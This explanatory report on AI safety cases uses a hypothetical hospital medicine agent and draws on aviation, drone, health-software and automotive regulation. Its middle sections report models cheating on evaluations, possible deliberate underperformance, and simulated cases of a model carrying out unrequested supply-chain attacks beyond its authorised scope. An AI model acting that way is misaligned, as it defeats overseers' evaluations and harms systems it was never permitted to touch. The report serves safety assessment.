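Claim 5 requires elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers try different prompts, give the model tools and train it further on examples of the task. They may still underestimate the model, because an attacker may have better tools or a private collection of software flaws to train it on. A model could also underperform deliberately, which is one form of the wider problem of models that recognise tests. Goemans and colleagues advise setting the threshold low enough to leave a margin for some of these errors.

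The test score at the bottom is a measurement, but every step above it needs judgement. Goemans and colleagues decline to give the top claim a numerical risk limit, because linking test scores to such a limit would suggest more rigour than the science allows. They also treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later research assign probabilities. If a reviewer was 90% confident in each of the four inferences from claim 5 up to claim 1, and those doubts were independent, the reviewer would be only about 66% confident that all four held.

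### Why inability claims have weakened

Models reached the template's example threshold quickly. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, their success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. AISI's tasks are not the ones in the template, but by the end of 2025 a developer with an apprentice-level threshold would have struggled to make the argument.

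OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said that the company could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities in its strongest model, the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Because the developer has the burden of proof, OpenAI's statement was enough to end an inability argument at that level, before anyone had shown that Astra met either condition.

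OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September, the company's first at this level. Experts had used Astra to find unknown flaws in a protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. The case for releasing Astra therefore had to rest on safeguards and the model's behaviour, much as Clymer and colleagues had predicted. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to talk it out of its rules on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try again after a refusal, so this figure alone would be weak support for release. OpenAI also monitors use and restricts access to the most advanced capabilities.

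AISI's cyber ranges provide evidence from outside the company. A cyber range is a simulated network where testers check whether a model can complete an attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

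AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

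The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network was small, with automated protection but no security staff to respond, and one Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports.

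These caveats make it hard to predict what would happen to a real company, but they do little to restore an inability claim. A developer who replies that a real network would have alert security staff is making a control argument and needs evidence about the staff. The configuration error makes the test more relevant to the hospital. AISI, quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, called the models' starting point "a position of assumed compromise", meaning that they began as if an intruder had already got in. An agent that orders medicines also works from inside the network, with a valid account. If the hospital used a model this strong, it could not safely assume that the agent was unable to leave the pharmacy system. It would have to argue that the agent would not try, or that something would stop it.

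GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are much weaker evidence that it lacks an ability than the newer models' successes are that they have one. AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability. On The Last Ones, success rates were still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. AISI considers even the Zero Energy results a minimum estimate of capability.

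### How many clean trials the hospital needs

The number of attempts also matters, and the hospital can calculate how many it needs. As before, *p* is the probability that the medicine agent places a seriously harmful order. Suppose that trials are independent and *p* is the same in each. The probability of seeing no such order in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean run has a probability of only 5%:

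(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean run.

The hospital's limit is 1 in 730,000. If it does not rely on the pharmacist's check, 3/*n* must be no more than 1/730,000, so *n* must be at least about 2.19 million. At 200 orders a day, this is 30 years of work without a dangerous order. A three-month trial of 18,000 orders, none of them dangerous, would give an upper bound of 1 in 6,000, roughly 120 times the limit. If one dangerous order occurred during the 30-year trial, the agent might still meet the limit, but the hospital would need about 3.46 million orders in total to show this.

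The agent could work through old records much faster than new patients arrive, so the computing time is manageable. But the hospital produces only 73,000 orders a year, so 2.19 million orders would require 30 years of records. Somebody would also have to judge whether each of the agent's orders was safe, which would take 36,500 hours at one minute per order.

Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* made the original argument about software in 1993, for systems such as aircraft controls. A common target for the most dangerous failures in civil aircraft is one in a billion flying hours. By the 3/*n* rule, engineers would need three billion failure-free hours to show that a system meets it, or about 340,000 years of continuous testing.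 Littlewood and Strigini add that someone who starts with no other information about a system and sees it run without failure for some period should expect only about an even chance that it will run for the same period again without failure.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could avoid the problem by combining several separately written versions of a program. Multiplying the versions' failure rates would give a very low combined rate, but the calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently, and demonstrating that would also take an impractical amount of testing. The hospital would face the same difficulty if it had a second AI model check the first.

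The same calculation applies to evaluations meant to show that a model lacks a capability. A model that fails all ten attempts at a cyber range could still have a success rate as high as 26%, which would be enough for an attacker who can afford repeated attempts. This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/*n* is a poor approximation for so few trials.

### Trials that count for less

The 2.19 million figure holds only if each trial provides new information. Suppose the testers take 2,190 patient records and generate 1,000 variations of each by changing names, ages and wording. If the agent treats all variations of a record alike, the testers have in effect run only 2,190 trials, and the upper bound is 1 in 730. Most cases would fall between these extremes. As a rough correction, survey statisticians divide the number of trials, *n*, by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of variations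 per record and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With *k* at 1,000 and ρ at 0.1, the 2.19 million trials provide about as much information as 21,700 independent ones.

A real agent's errors are likely to be correlated because many of them can come from a single misunderstanding. If the model misreads an abbreviation for a dose, it may do so for every patient whose doctor uses that abbreviation. If the tests came from a ward where nobody uses it, they could miss the error, which could then harm several patients in the first week of deployment.

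The bound also applies only to the kinds of order in the tests. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the hospital's orders is for a patient on dialysis, the testers left these patients out, and the agent gets 1 in 100 of their orders dangerously wrong. The agent would place about one dangerous order in every 100,000, more than seven times the limit, even if it made no other mistakes. More trials without dialysis patients would never reveal this. The hospital could pool records from other hospitals to reach 2.19 million, but their patients and ways of writing notes might differ from its own.

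*Safety Cases* uses "distribution shift" to mean that conditions in use differ from those in the tests. It uses "black swans" for inputs that cause catastrophic misbehaviour and are too rare to turn up in an evaluation but common enough to occur in use. If the agent failed on exactly 1 order in 730,000, a random test of 10,000 orders would miss the problem almost 99% of the time. Evaluators also have to decide which old trials still count after the model changes.

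Reducing the number of trials seems more promising than waiting 30 years. The hospital might restrict the agent to a list of drugs and doses so that only 1% of its orders could seriously harm anyone if they were wrong. It would then need to show a failure rate of at most 1 in 7,300 on that 1%, which takes about 21,900 independent trials without a failure. The hospital would also have to show that the other 99% could not cause serious harm, but a pharmacist can review the list and the software can enforce it. Counting the pharmacist's check of each order could reduce the number of trials further, if the hospital can show how often that check works.

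### How the scoring rule changes the result

All these calculations assume that testers agree on what counts as a failure. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, had trouble with this assumption when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids, such as extracting hidden code that contains the expected answer.

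| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model and the same set of tasks. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

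METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this inability claim on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but a safety case that cites it should present it as an expert judgement, not as a finding established by the 11.3-hour figure.

The right scoring rule depends on the claim. For an inability claim, counting cheating as failure is the least cautious choice, because it gives the lowest estimate of what the model can do. A careful developer would also check whether its conclusion holds under the other two rules. For a trustworthiness claim, the cheating itself is the important result. Suppose the medicine agent finds a doctor's account still logged in, uses it to look up an allergy, and orders the correct antibiotic. A test that examined only the final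 order would record a success, but the hospital would probably want to count the run as a failure. The hospital should choose the scoring rule before the test and write it in the safety case.

This problem is unlikely to be limited to one model or one testing group. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports AISI's finding that every model it tested in its cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. AISI defines cheating as any action a model takes to achieve the task's goal that is outside the task's scope or explicitly prohibited.

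### Unrequested attacks in simulation

In September 2026, AISI reported behaviour of this kind with potentially more serious consequences. It gave OpenAI's models a security test in a simulated environment and recorded how often they completed a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people rely on). Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of the test. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

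AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with the classifiers designed to block cyberattacks switched off. The test involved no real systems. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

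AISI's simulations rule out a claim that Astra reliably stays within its authorised scope in every setting. Astra also attacked more often in them than the two older models. The result does not mean that 29.2% of Astra's tasks in ordinary use would lead to an attack, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, a real supervisor might have answered Astra's question with a plain "no", and most users don't ask for anything resembling a security test. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently.

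The finding matters even though it comes from a simulation, because agents have also acted out of scope with live internet access. In July, AISI had run cyber evaluations with such access and recorded 19 out-of-scope actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, two of them by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, which AISI identifies as a possible contributing cause. The lack of explicit instructions may explain some of the July actions, but not why Astra attacked simulated internet targets after AISI had clarified the scope.

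OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. In a simulation based on an earlier incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests to access surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. Astra never did, and OpenAI called it "our most aligned model to date". Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in another OpenAI simulation, based on its staff's coding work, Astra received 34 of the more serious warning flags across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

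Both sets of results can be correct, because Astra may be better at resisting one temptation and worse at resisting another. Even its clean result doesn't establish a rate of zero. No attempts in 300 tests, for example, would be compatible with a rate of up to 1%. A deployer whose work resembled OpenAI's coding tasks could reasonably give that simulation more weight. The hospital's work resembles neither company coding nor a security test, so the hospital would need trials with its own harness and permissions, including some in which the agent can finish its task only by going outside its scope.

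AISI considers past incidents a valuable source for such trials and believes testers could use them on a much larger scale. A full assessment would also have to find failures that no previous model has shown, which AISI calls "an urgent and open technical question".

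## How other industries authorise people, procedures and equipment together

Testing the medicine agent cannot show whether the pharmacist who checks its orders is trained, rested and willing to reject one. Regulators in several industries ask for evidence about the people as well as the machine, because they authorise the whole operation. European air traffic control has the most explicit rules.

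### Air traffic control and the functional system

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017) has applied to air traffic services in the EU since January 2020. It regulates the "functional system", which it defines as "a combination of procedures, human resources and equipment, including hardware and software". A functional system includes, for example, a radar screen, the controller who watches it and the written rule for handing an aircraft over to the next controller.

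The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) confirms in *FAQ n.139190* that the approval of a device does not cover its installation. A provider that buys the device must assess the installation as a change to its own functional system.

An organisation needs a certificate from a national authority before it can control air traffic. It must run a safety management system and appoint an accountable manager with the power to ensure that safe operation is paid for. It also needs a process for keeping staff trained and competent, and policies on controllers' stress, fatigue and use of drugs and alcohol. The European Commission expects technicians to complete basic training, qualification training and training on the particular equipment they look after, followed by continuation training.

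The certificate has no expiry date, but each later change to the functional system goes through a separate process:

1. The provider notifies the authority of the change.
2. It assesses the equipment, procedures and human roles that it is changing, how they interact with everything else, the move into service, and any planned way of running with part of the system out of action.
3. It writes an argument that its safety criteria are valid, that the changed system will meet them and that it will go on meeting them. It also specifies what it will monitor to show this.
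4. The authority decides whether to review the argument. It must do so if the argument is likely to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider and the possible consequences are severe enough for the combination to be significant.
5. After a review, the authority approves the argument, perhaps with conditions, or rejects it and gives reasons. The provider may put into service only the parts of the change whose argument the authority has approved.

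This is effectively a safety case, though it isn't called one. The authority doesn't read every argument, but it approves in advance the procedures each provider uses to manage changes, and the provider must follow them even when a change isn't reviewed. A hospital's first medicine agent would be a strong candidate for review under step 4, because the hospital would never have written such an argument before and a wrong order can kill a patient.

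Under the safety criteria in step 3, the system must normally be expected to be at least as safe after the change as before. A provider may depart from this only by arguing that later improvements will offset a temporary loss of safety, or that a permanent loss brings other benefits. A hospital that expected its agent to save doctors' time but cause a few more wrong orders would have to write down that trade-off and defend it.

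The Commission also divides the argument between organisations. A company that supplies radar data or radio links has to show that its service will behave "only as specified in the specified context", not that air traffic is safe. The air traffic provider builds its safety argument on that assurance, just as a hospital builds its own case on a developer's guarantee. Where a change affects several providers, the Commission also requires them to work out together how they depend on each other, and each may use only assumptions that the others have agreed. An AI developer would struggle to show that a general-purpose model will behave "only as specified", because nobody has a complete specification of how such a model should behave.

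### From specification to monitoring

The regulation requires an argument but leaves its structure fairly open. EUROCONTROL's *Safety Case Development Manual* (2006) provides a structure. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates European air traffic management, wrote the manual mainly for its own programmes, at a time when European rules did not explicitly oblige anyone to write a safety case. Its later training slides list a newer edition of the manual alongside the 2017 regulation.

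The manual distinguishes unit safety cases from project safety cases. A unit safety case covers a continuing service, such as one control centre's daily work, and combines predictions with the results of audits, surveys and monitoring. A project safety case covers one substantial change, and only the risks that the change creates or alters. EUROCONTROL divides the top claim of a project safety case into four claims that follow the stages of the change. The hospital could use the same four claims for its medicine agent.

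| Stage | EUROCONTROL's claim | What the hospital would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The change is acceptably safe in principle, provided that people implement the safety requirements completely and correctly. | If the agent misses allergies no more often than the limit allows, and the pharmacist has enough time for each order, serious harm will be rare enough. |
| Implementation | The system that people have built meets those requirements. | The agent meets its limit on the hospital's own records, and the pharmacy has hired and trained enough pharmacists. |
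| Migration | Moving to the new system will not endanger the service that is running. | Nobody will order a drug twice in the weeks when some wards use the agent and others still order by hand. |
| Operation | Monitoring will show that the change is acceptably safe in service. | The pharmacy counts the dangerous orders that it stops and those that reach patients, and somebody acts on the figures. |

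Most discussion of AI safety cases concerns the second row, especially the half about the agent. The third row is easy to forget because the danger it covers lasts only a few weeks. EUROCONTROL considers this period too short for a numerical target and asks only that the provider reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. In air traffic management, that test is rarely enough on its own for the other stages, because a provider could do everything practicable and still end up with more risk than before.

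Specification covers what the system must do when it works, as well as how rarely it may fail. Specifying both helps with an agent, because the hospital might otherwise spend months measuring wrong orders and never ask whether the agent, when working perfectly, gives the pharmacist the information needed to check an order.

Once the new arrangement has settled, the provider updates its unit case with the information from the project case, and this becomes the baseline for the next change. If experience in service differs significantly from the predictions, the provider may have to reopen the project case. The hospital would probably have no baseline. A project case may argue that the change makes things no worse, but only if somebody has defined the earlier situation well and can show, or reasonably assume, that it was safe. Few hospitals could state how often their doctors' orders would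 have caused serious harm without the pharmacist's check. The hospital could measure this before the agent arrives, with much less work than running 2.19 million trials, but could not measure it once the doctors stop placing orders.

EUROCONTROL often designs a new way of working that national providers then put into practice. When it does, it writes a preliminary safety case covering only the first stage, and guidance for whoever has to write the rest. The preliminary case is probably the best existing model for how an AI developer could present its conditions of use, because it includes an argument that meeting the conditions is enough for safety.

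The manual also gives a reason to rank some evidence of staff competence higher than the Ministry of Defence does. EUROCONTROL separates direct evidence, which shows that the system meets an objective, from backing evidence, which shows that the direct evidence is trustworthy. The expertise of the team that analysed the hazards is backing evidence, because no reader could deduce it from the finished list of hazards. The analyst's training certificate remains weak evidence, as the ministry says. Controllers' competence is different because the manual counts people as part of the system, and it places evidence of their competence within the argument for a continuing service. By the same reasoning, the pharmacist's skill at catching dangerous orders is a property of the system, and the hospital can measure it directly by slipping known errors among the real orders and counting how many the pharmacist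 misses.

### Licences that lapse

An air traffic controller's authorisation is much narrower than a doctor's or a pharmacist's. EASA's *ATCO.B.001 Student air traffic controller licence* allows a trainee to handle live traffic only under an instructor's supervision. A qualified controller's licence carries a rating for a type of service, such as approach control with radar, and a unit endorsement for particular sectors or working positions. A controller with ten years' experience at one airport must still complete the training for the new unit before starting work at another.

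The endorsement lasts at most three years. To renew it, the controller must have worked a minimum number of hours, taken refresher training and passed an assessment in the three months before it expires. Each provider's competence scheme also sets the longest break a controller may take from the position, which cannot exceed 90 days. A controller whose endorsement has expired must complete the unit's training course again. EASA advises that a controller who fails part of an assessment should stop working in that position until they pass a later one. The provider writes the competence scheme, and the national authority approves it.

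Assessors watch controllers handle live traffic. Emergencies and other unusual situations seldom occur during these assessments, so controllers practise them mainly on simulators. Oral examinations test whether controllers know what to do and why. Radar controllers also receive specific training in what to do when the radar fails. The hospital would need equivalent training for pharmacists and doctors in placing orders by hand when its agent is down, since they may not have done so for a year.

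Under the rules on hours, a controller who works as an instructor can meet up to half of the minimum hours with time spent instructing. Sitting beside someone who is doing the job evidently does not keep a person's own skill fully up to date. A pharmacist who used to prepare orders and now only watches an agent prepare them is in a similar position, so the hospital shouldn't assume that watching keeps up the pharmacist's skill as well as preparing orders would.

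Organisations can lose their authorisation too. The national authority audits each provider, normally within a 24-month cycle, which it can extend to 36 or 48 months for providers with a good record. The audits must cover how the provider ensures that its staff are competent. The European Commission divides the findings into two levels. A level 1 finding is a serious breach that significantly endangers flights or casts doubt on the provider's ability to continue, and having no accountable manager counts as one. The authority must then act immediately and may limit, suspend or revoke the certificate. For a lesser breach, the provider must find the root cause and correct it within an agreed time. If it fails, the authority can raise the finding to level 1.

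These powers extend to contractors. When an air traffic provider hires an uncertified company for part of its work, the provider must supervise that company and ensure that the authority has access to it. The provider must also report malfunctions that endangered the service to the authority and to the organisation that designed the equipment, normally within 72 hours of identifying them. A hospital with a similar duty would tell the developer about every near miss involving its agent, and the developer could then warn other hospitals using the same model.

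### Drones: more evidence where more people are at risk

Drone regulators deal with thousands of operators, from farmers to delivery companies, whereas air traffic control applies demanding rules to a small number of organisations. Drone regulators therefore require more evidence for more dangerous flights. One method for this is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), devised by JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. European authorities accept it as a basis for authorising flights that are too risky for the simplest rules but do not need the full certification that an airliner does.

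Under version 2.0, from 2019, an operator scores the risk to people on the ground based on the size of the drone and who lives beneath it. The operator also grades the risk of meeting another aircraft from *a* to *d*. Together these give a level from I to VI, which determines how robust the operator's evidence must be on 24 safety objectives. Several of these objectives concern people and procedures. Robustness covers both how much a measure improves safety and how well the operator has proved that it does.

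Suppose a company wants to inspect a pipeline with a drone two metres across, flying out of the pilot's sight. The company has an emergency plan of medium robustness and claims no other reductions in risk. Over thinly populated farmland in quiet, low-level airspace, the ground score is 4, the air grade is *b* and the level is III. Over a town, the ground score rises to 6 and the level to V.

| Evidence about | Farmland (level III) | Town (level V) |
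|---|---|---|
| The operator's competence | Medium: an outside body audits the company before its first flight. | High: the company holds an operating certificate, and an outside body keeps rechecking its competence. |
| Crew training | Medium: the company has a syllabus and gives theoretical and practical training. | High: an outside body approves the syllabus and verifies the crew's skills. |
| Procedures | High: an outside body validates the procedures and the flight tests behind them. | High: the same. |

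The drone and its software are the same in both columns, but the company needs stronger evidence about its staff when the drone flies over more people. At the lowest levels, it could declare that it had trained its crew and keep the records for inspection. In 2024, JARUS revised the method and replaced "sparsely populated" and "populated" with numbers of people per square kilometre, which are less open to interpretation.

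An AI deployer could copy this approach fairly easily. For the booking agent, the hospital might only have to declare that it has trained the clerks, while for the medicine agent, someone from outside would have to test the pharmacists. Scoring is the difficult part, because anyone can measure a drone and count the people under its route, but there is no agreed way to count the people an agent with access to a hospital's network might harm.

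### Health software in England

If the hospital is in England, it already has duties of this kind. Two NHS standards, whose current versions date from 2018, split the safety case for health software between the manufacturer (DCB0129) and the organisation that deploys it (DCB0160). The manufacturer and the deploying organisation must each keep a hazard log, write a clinical safety case report and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management. NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI software that writes up conversations between doctors and patients relies on the same two standards.

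The second standard matters most here because it requires the hospital to examine its own configuration, working practices and training rather than rely on the manufacturer's report. If the manufacturer assumed that a pharmacist would check every order, the hospital has to confirm that one will, including at night and on weekends.

The weak point is that the hospital judges its own evidence. Its clinical safety officer reviews the case and its management accepts the risk. No outside authority has to approve the report before the software goes live, and the hospital holds no software licence that an inspector could suspend. The two standards therefore divide the work much as air traffic control does, but with far less external control. A careless hospital could copy the manufacturer's hazards into its report and start using the agent, though a conscientious one would learn a good deal from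 writing the report.

### Self-driving vehicles: Uber and Cruise

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* names two notable failures of automated driving: the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and the suspension of Cruise's driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. The vehicles' software performed badly in both, but the investigations also found faults in the companies that no test of a vehicle would have revealed.

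An Uber test car hit Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to step in, but the operator was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traced to a poor safety culture.

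Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom checked the recordings, and it had no safety management system. The operator was meant to be a safeguard, much like the hospital's pharmacist. In the terms used for the medicine agent, Uber had no measured value of *m*, the fraction of dangerous errors that the human check misses, and it halved the crew without finding out how this would affect *m*. EU air traffic rules would have treated that decision as a change to the functional system and required a safety argument for it, even though the car itself had not changed.

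Cruise's failure came after a collision. On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi's software misread the impact as a collision from the side and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. According to the department, Cruise had initially shown it footage only up to the first stop. Lawyers hired by Cruise later reported that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, but a poor internet connection hampered playback and staff did not tell them about the dragging. The lawyers blamed weak leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators.

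A safety case that relies on learning from incidents assumes that the company will report them honestly. Cruise's permits show one remedy if it does not. The authority could stop the service without first proving that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes organisational duties part of authorising a vehicle. Each authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for how it drives, and that company must be of good repute, financially sound and capable of meeting its obligations. For journeys with nobody in charge inside the vehicle, the Act provides for a separately licensed operator to oversee the vehicle and deal with problems such as breakdowns. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. In 2025 the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. UN Regulation No. 157,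 which covers automated lane-keeping, already requires a manufacturer to satisfy the approval authority that its safety management system works. Drafts of a broader UN regulation on automated driving combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system with a safety case, vehicle tests and monitoring in service.

### Defence: the parts of a capability

The Ministry of Defence plans new capabilities along eight "lines of development": training, equipment, personnel, information, concepts and doctrine, organisation, infrastructure, and logistics. Equipment is only one of the eight, because a regiment that receives a new vehicle without trained crews, spare parts or an agreed way of fighting with it cannot do the job. The list is a planning aid and includes no safety argument, but a deployer could use it to check its definition of the system. For the medicine agent, "infrastructure"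 would include the network connection, and "doctrine" would include the hospital's view of when a pharmacist should overrule the agent.

The ministry's policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, dates from November 2024 and applies throughout the life of an AI system. It makes senior officers in the main parts of the ministry responsible for how their organisations use AI, and the cases with the greatest ethical risk must be referred to a higher level. In practice the ministry judges its own projects, as the English hospital does, but its internal reviewers have more power to stop a project than the hospital's do.

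### What carries over to AI agents

Two principles from these industries require no new science. The first, which transfers most easily, is that authorisation should cover the whole operation, including its staff. If the hospital halves the number of pharmacists, it has changed the system as surely as if it had replaced the model, and it should have to argue that the result is still safe. The second is that a person's authorisation can lapse separately from the machine's. A pharmacist back from six months' leave could requalify to handle the agent's orders while colleagues carry on working with it.

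Feakins and colleagues suggest that organisational evidence matters more as AI systems improve, since a more capable and opaque system is more likely to need a safe organisation around it. They object to a paper by Hilton and others which, as they read it, implies that arguments about organisation and training culture are relevant only for systems of low capability. Uber's case partly supports Feakins and colleagues, because the company most needed an alert operator when its software was doing nearly all the driving. But a pharmacist can stop a bad order only if they can recognise it. Similarly, if supervisors cannot follow an agent's work, a well-run organisation is still necessary but no longer provides a reliable check on each decision.

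The older regimes also depend on three conditions that an AI deployer may not have.

These industries authorise narrow tasks. An air traffic controller's endorsement covers named sectors, and an assessor can list most of what happens there, including the emergencies. The medicine agent comes fairly close to this if the hospital restricts it to a list of drugs. An assessor could not list most of what could happen with an agent that has a general instruction and internet access, and there is no syllabus for examining that agent or its supervisor.

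Air traffic control equipment changes slowly enough for rules and training to keep up. When the European Union amended its training rules for controllers in 2025, it delayed the start date to give providers time to adapt, and it allowed some courses begun under the old rules to count if trainees finish them by June 2029. A hospital might go through several AI models in that time. Regulators of vehicles and medical devices have begun to write rules for frequent software updates, but regulators of air traffic control mostly assume that a provider can complete its safety argument before the next change.

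The third condition is a licensed workforce. Controllers and pilots of riskier drone flights have recognised training and independent examiners. The pharmacist has a licence to practise pharmacy, but no professional body certifies people to supervise AI agents. The hospital could create its own endorsement, requiring a minimum number of checked orders, a test with planted errors and a limit on time away from the work. However, the test would not be independent, because the hospital would set it, mark it and rely on the result.

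A new controller works under supervision, passes an examination and is then licensed for one position. Supervised practice is sensible for an agent too, and the hospital should certainly restrict it to one job at first, but it needs different rules for renewal. Controllers lose skill when they stop practising, so their authorisation depends on recent hours and expires after a fixed time. An unchanged model does not lose skill after 90 days without practice, but its developer can replace it overnight with one that has never placed an order in that hospital. The agent's endorsement should therefore expire whenever the model or its harness changes, while the pharmacist's should expire after a fixed time.

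## Showing that an organisation is ready to run an AI agent

Before the medicine agent places its first order, the hospital's chief executive has to accept that the hospital is ready for it. Organisational readiness means having the staff, training, procedures, authority and equipment needed to run an agent safely. A claim of readiness this broad is almost impossible to disprove, because every hospital has some staff, training and procedures. The safety case needs more specific claims that the hospital could find to be false before a patient is harmed.

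### Six claims that could turn out to be false

| Claim | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Enough pharmacists are on duty to check every order. | A staffing plan | The shifts people actually worked, including nights and sick leave, and the length of the queue at the busiest hour |
| Pharmacists can spot the agent's errors. | Attendance records from a training course | The share of planted errors that pharmacists catch during ordinary shifts |
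| An alarm reaches someone who can act on it. | A list of who receives which alarm | The time from a test alarm to somebody stopping the agent, measured at night and on a Sunday |
| The person on duty has the authority to stop the agent. | A policy that grants it | Past cases of people using it, and an exercise in which a junior pharmacist has to |
| Staff can carry out the emergency procedures. | A procedure with a manager's signature | A timed drill in which the wards order by hand for half a day |
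| The people who judge safety are independent of the people who want the agent in use. | An organisation chart | Cases in which the safety team delayed or refused something, and what happened next |

The weak evidence is still worth having. A hospital with no written rule about who may stop the agent will probably lose time arguing about it. But a hospital could collect everything in the middle column before anybody had used the agent, so none of it shows how people perform. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for AI from past disasters and counts "symbolic compliance" among the hazards, because people can carry out risk management as an end in itself, without reducing any risk. Feakins and colleagues make a similar point about whole safety cases, which can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision somebody has already made.

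The hospital should carefully measure how staff respond to alarms, because several people may have to act in turn. An engineer could trigger a test alarm at three in the morning and time how long staff take to notice it, decide what it means and cut off the agent's account. If this took 45 minutes, the agent would place about six more orders at its average rate of 200 a day, and staff would have to find and recheck those too. The hospital should also count false alarms. If the software raises 20 alarms a day and one a month is real, a pharmacist who has correctly dismissed nearly 600 in a row may well dismiss the real one.

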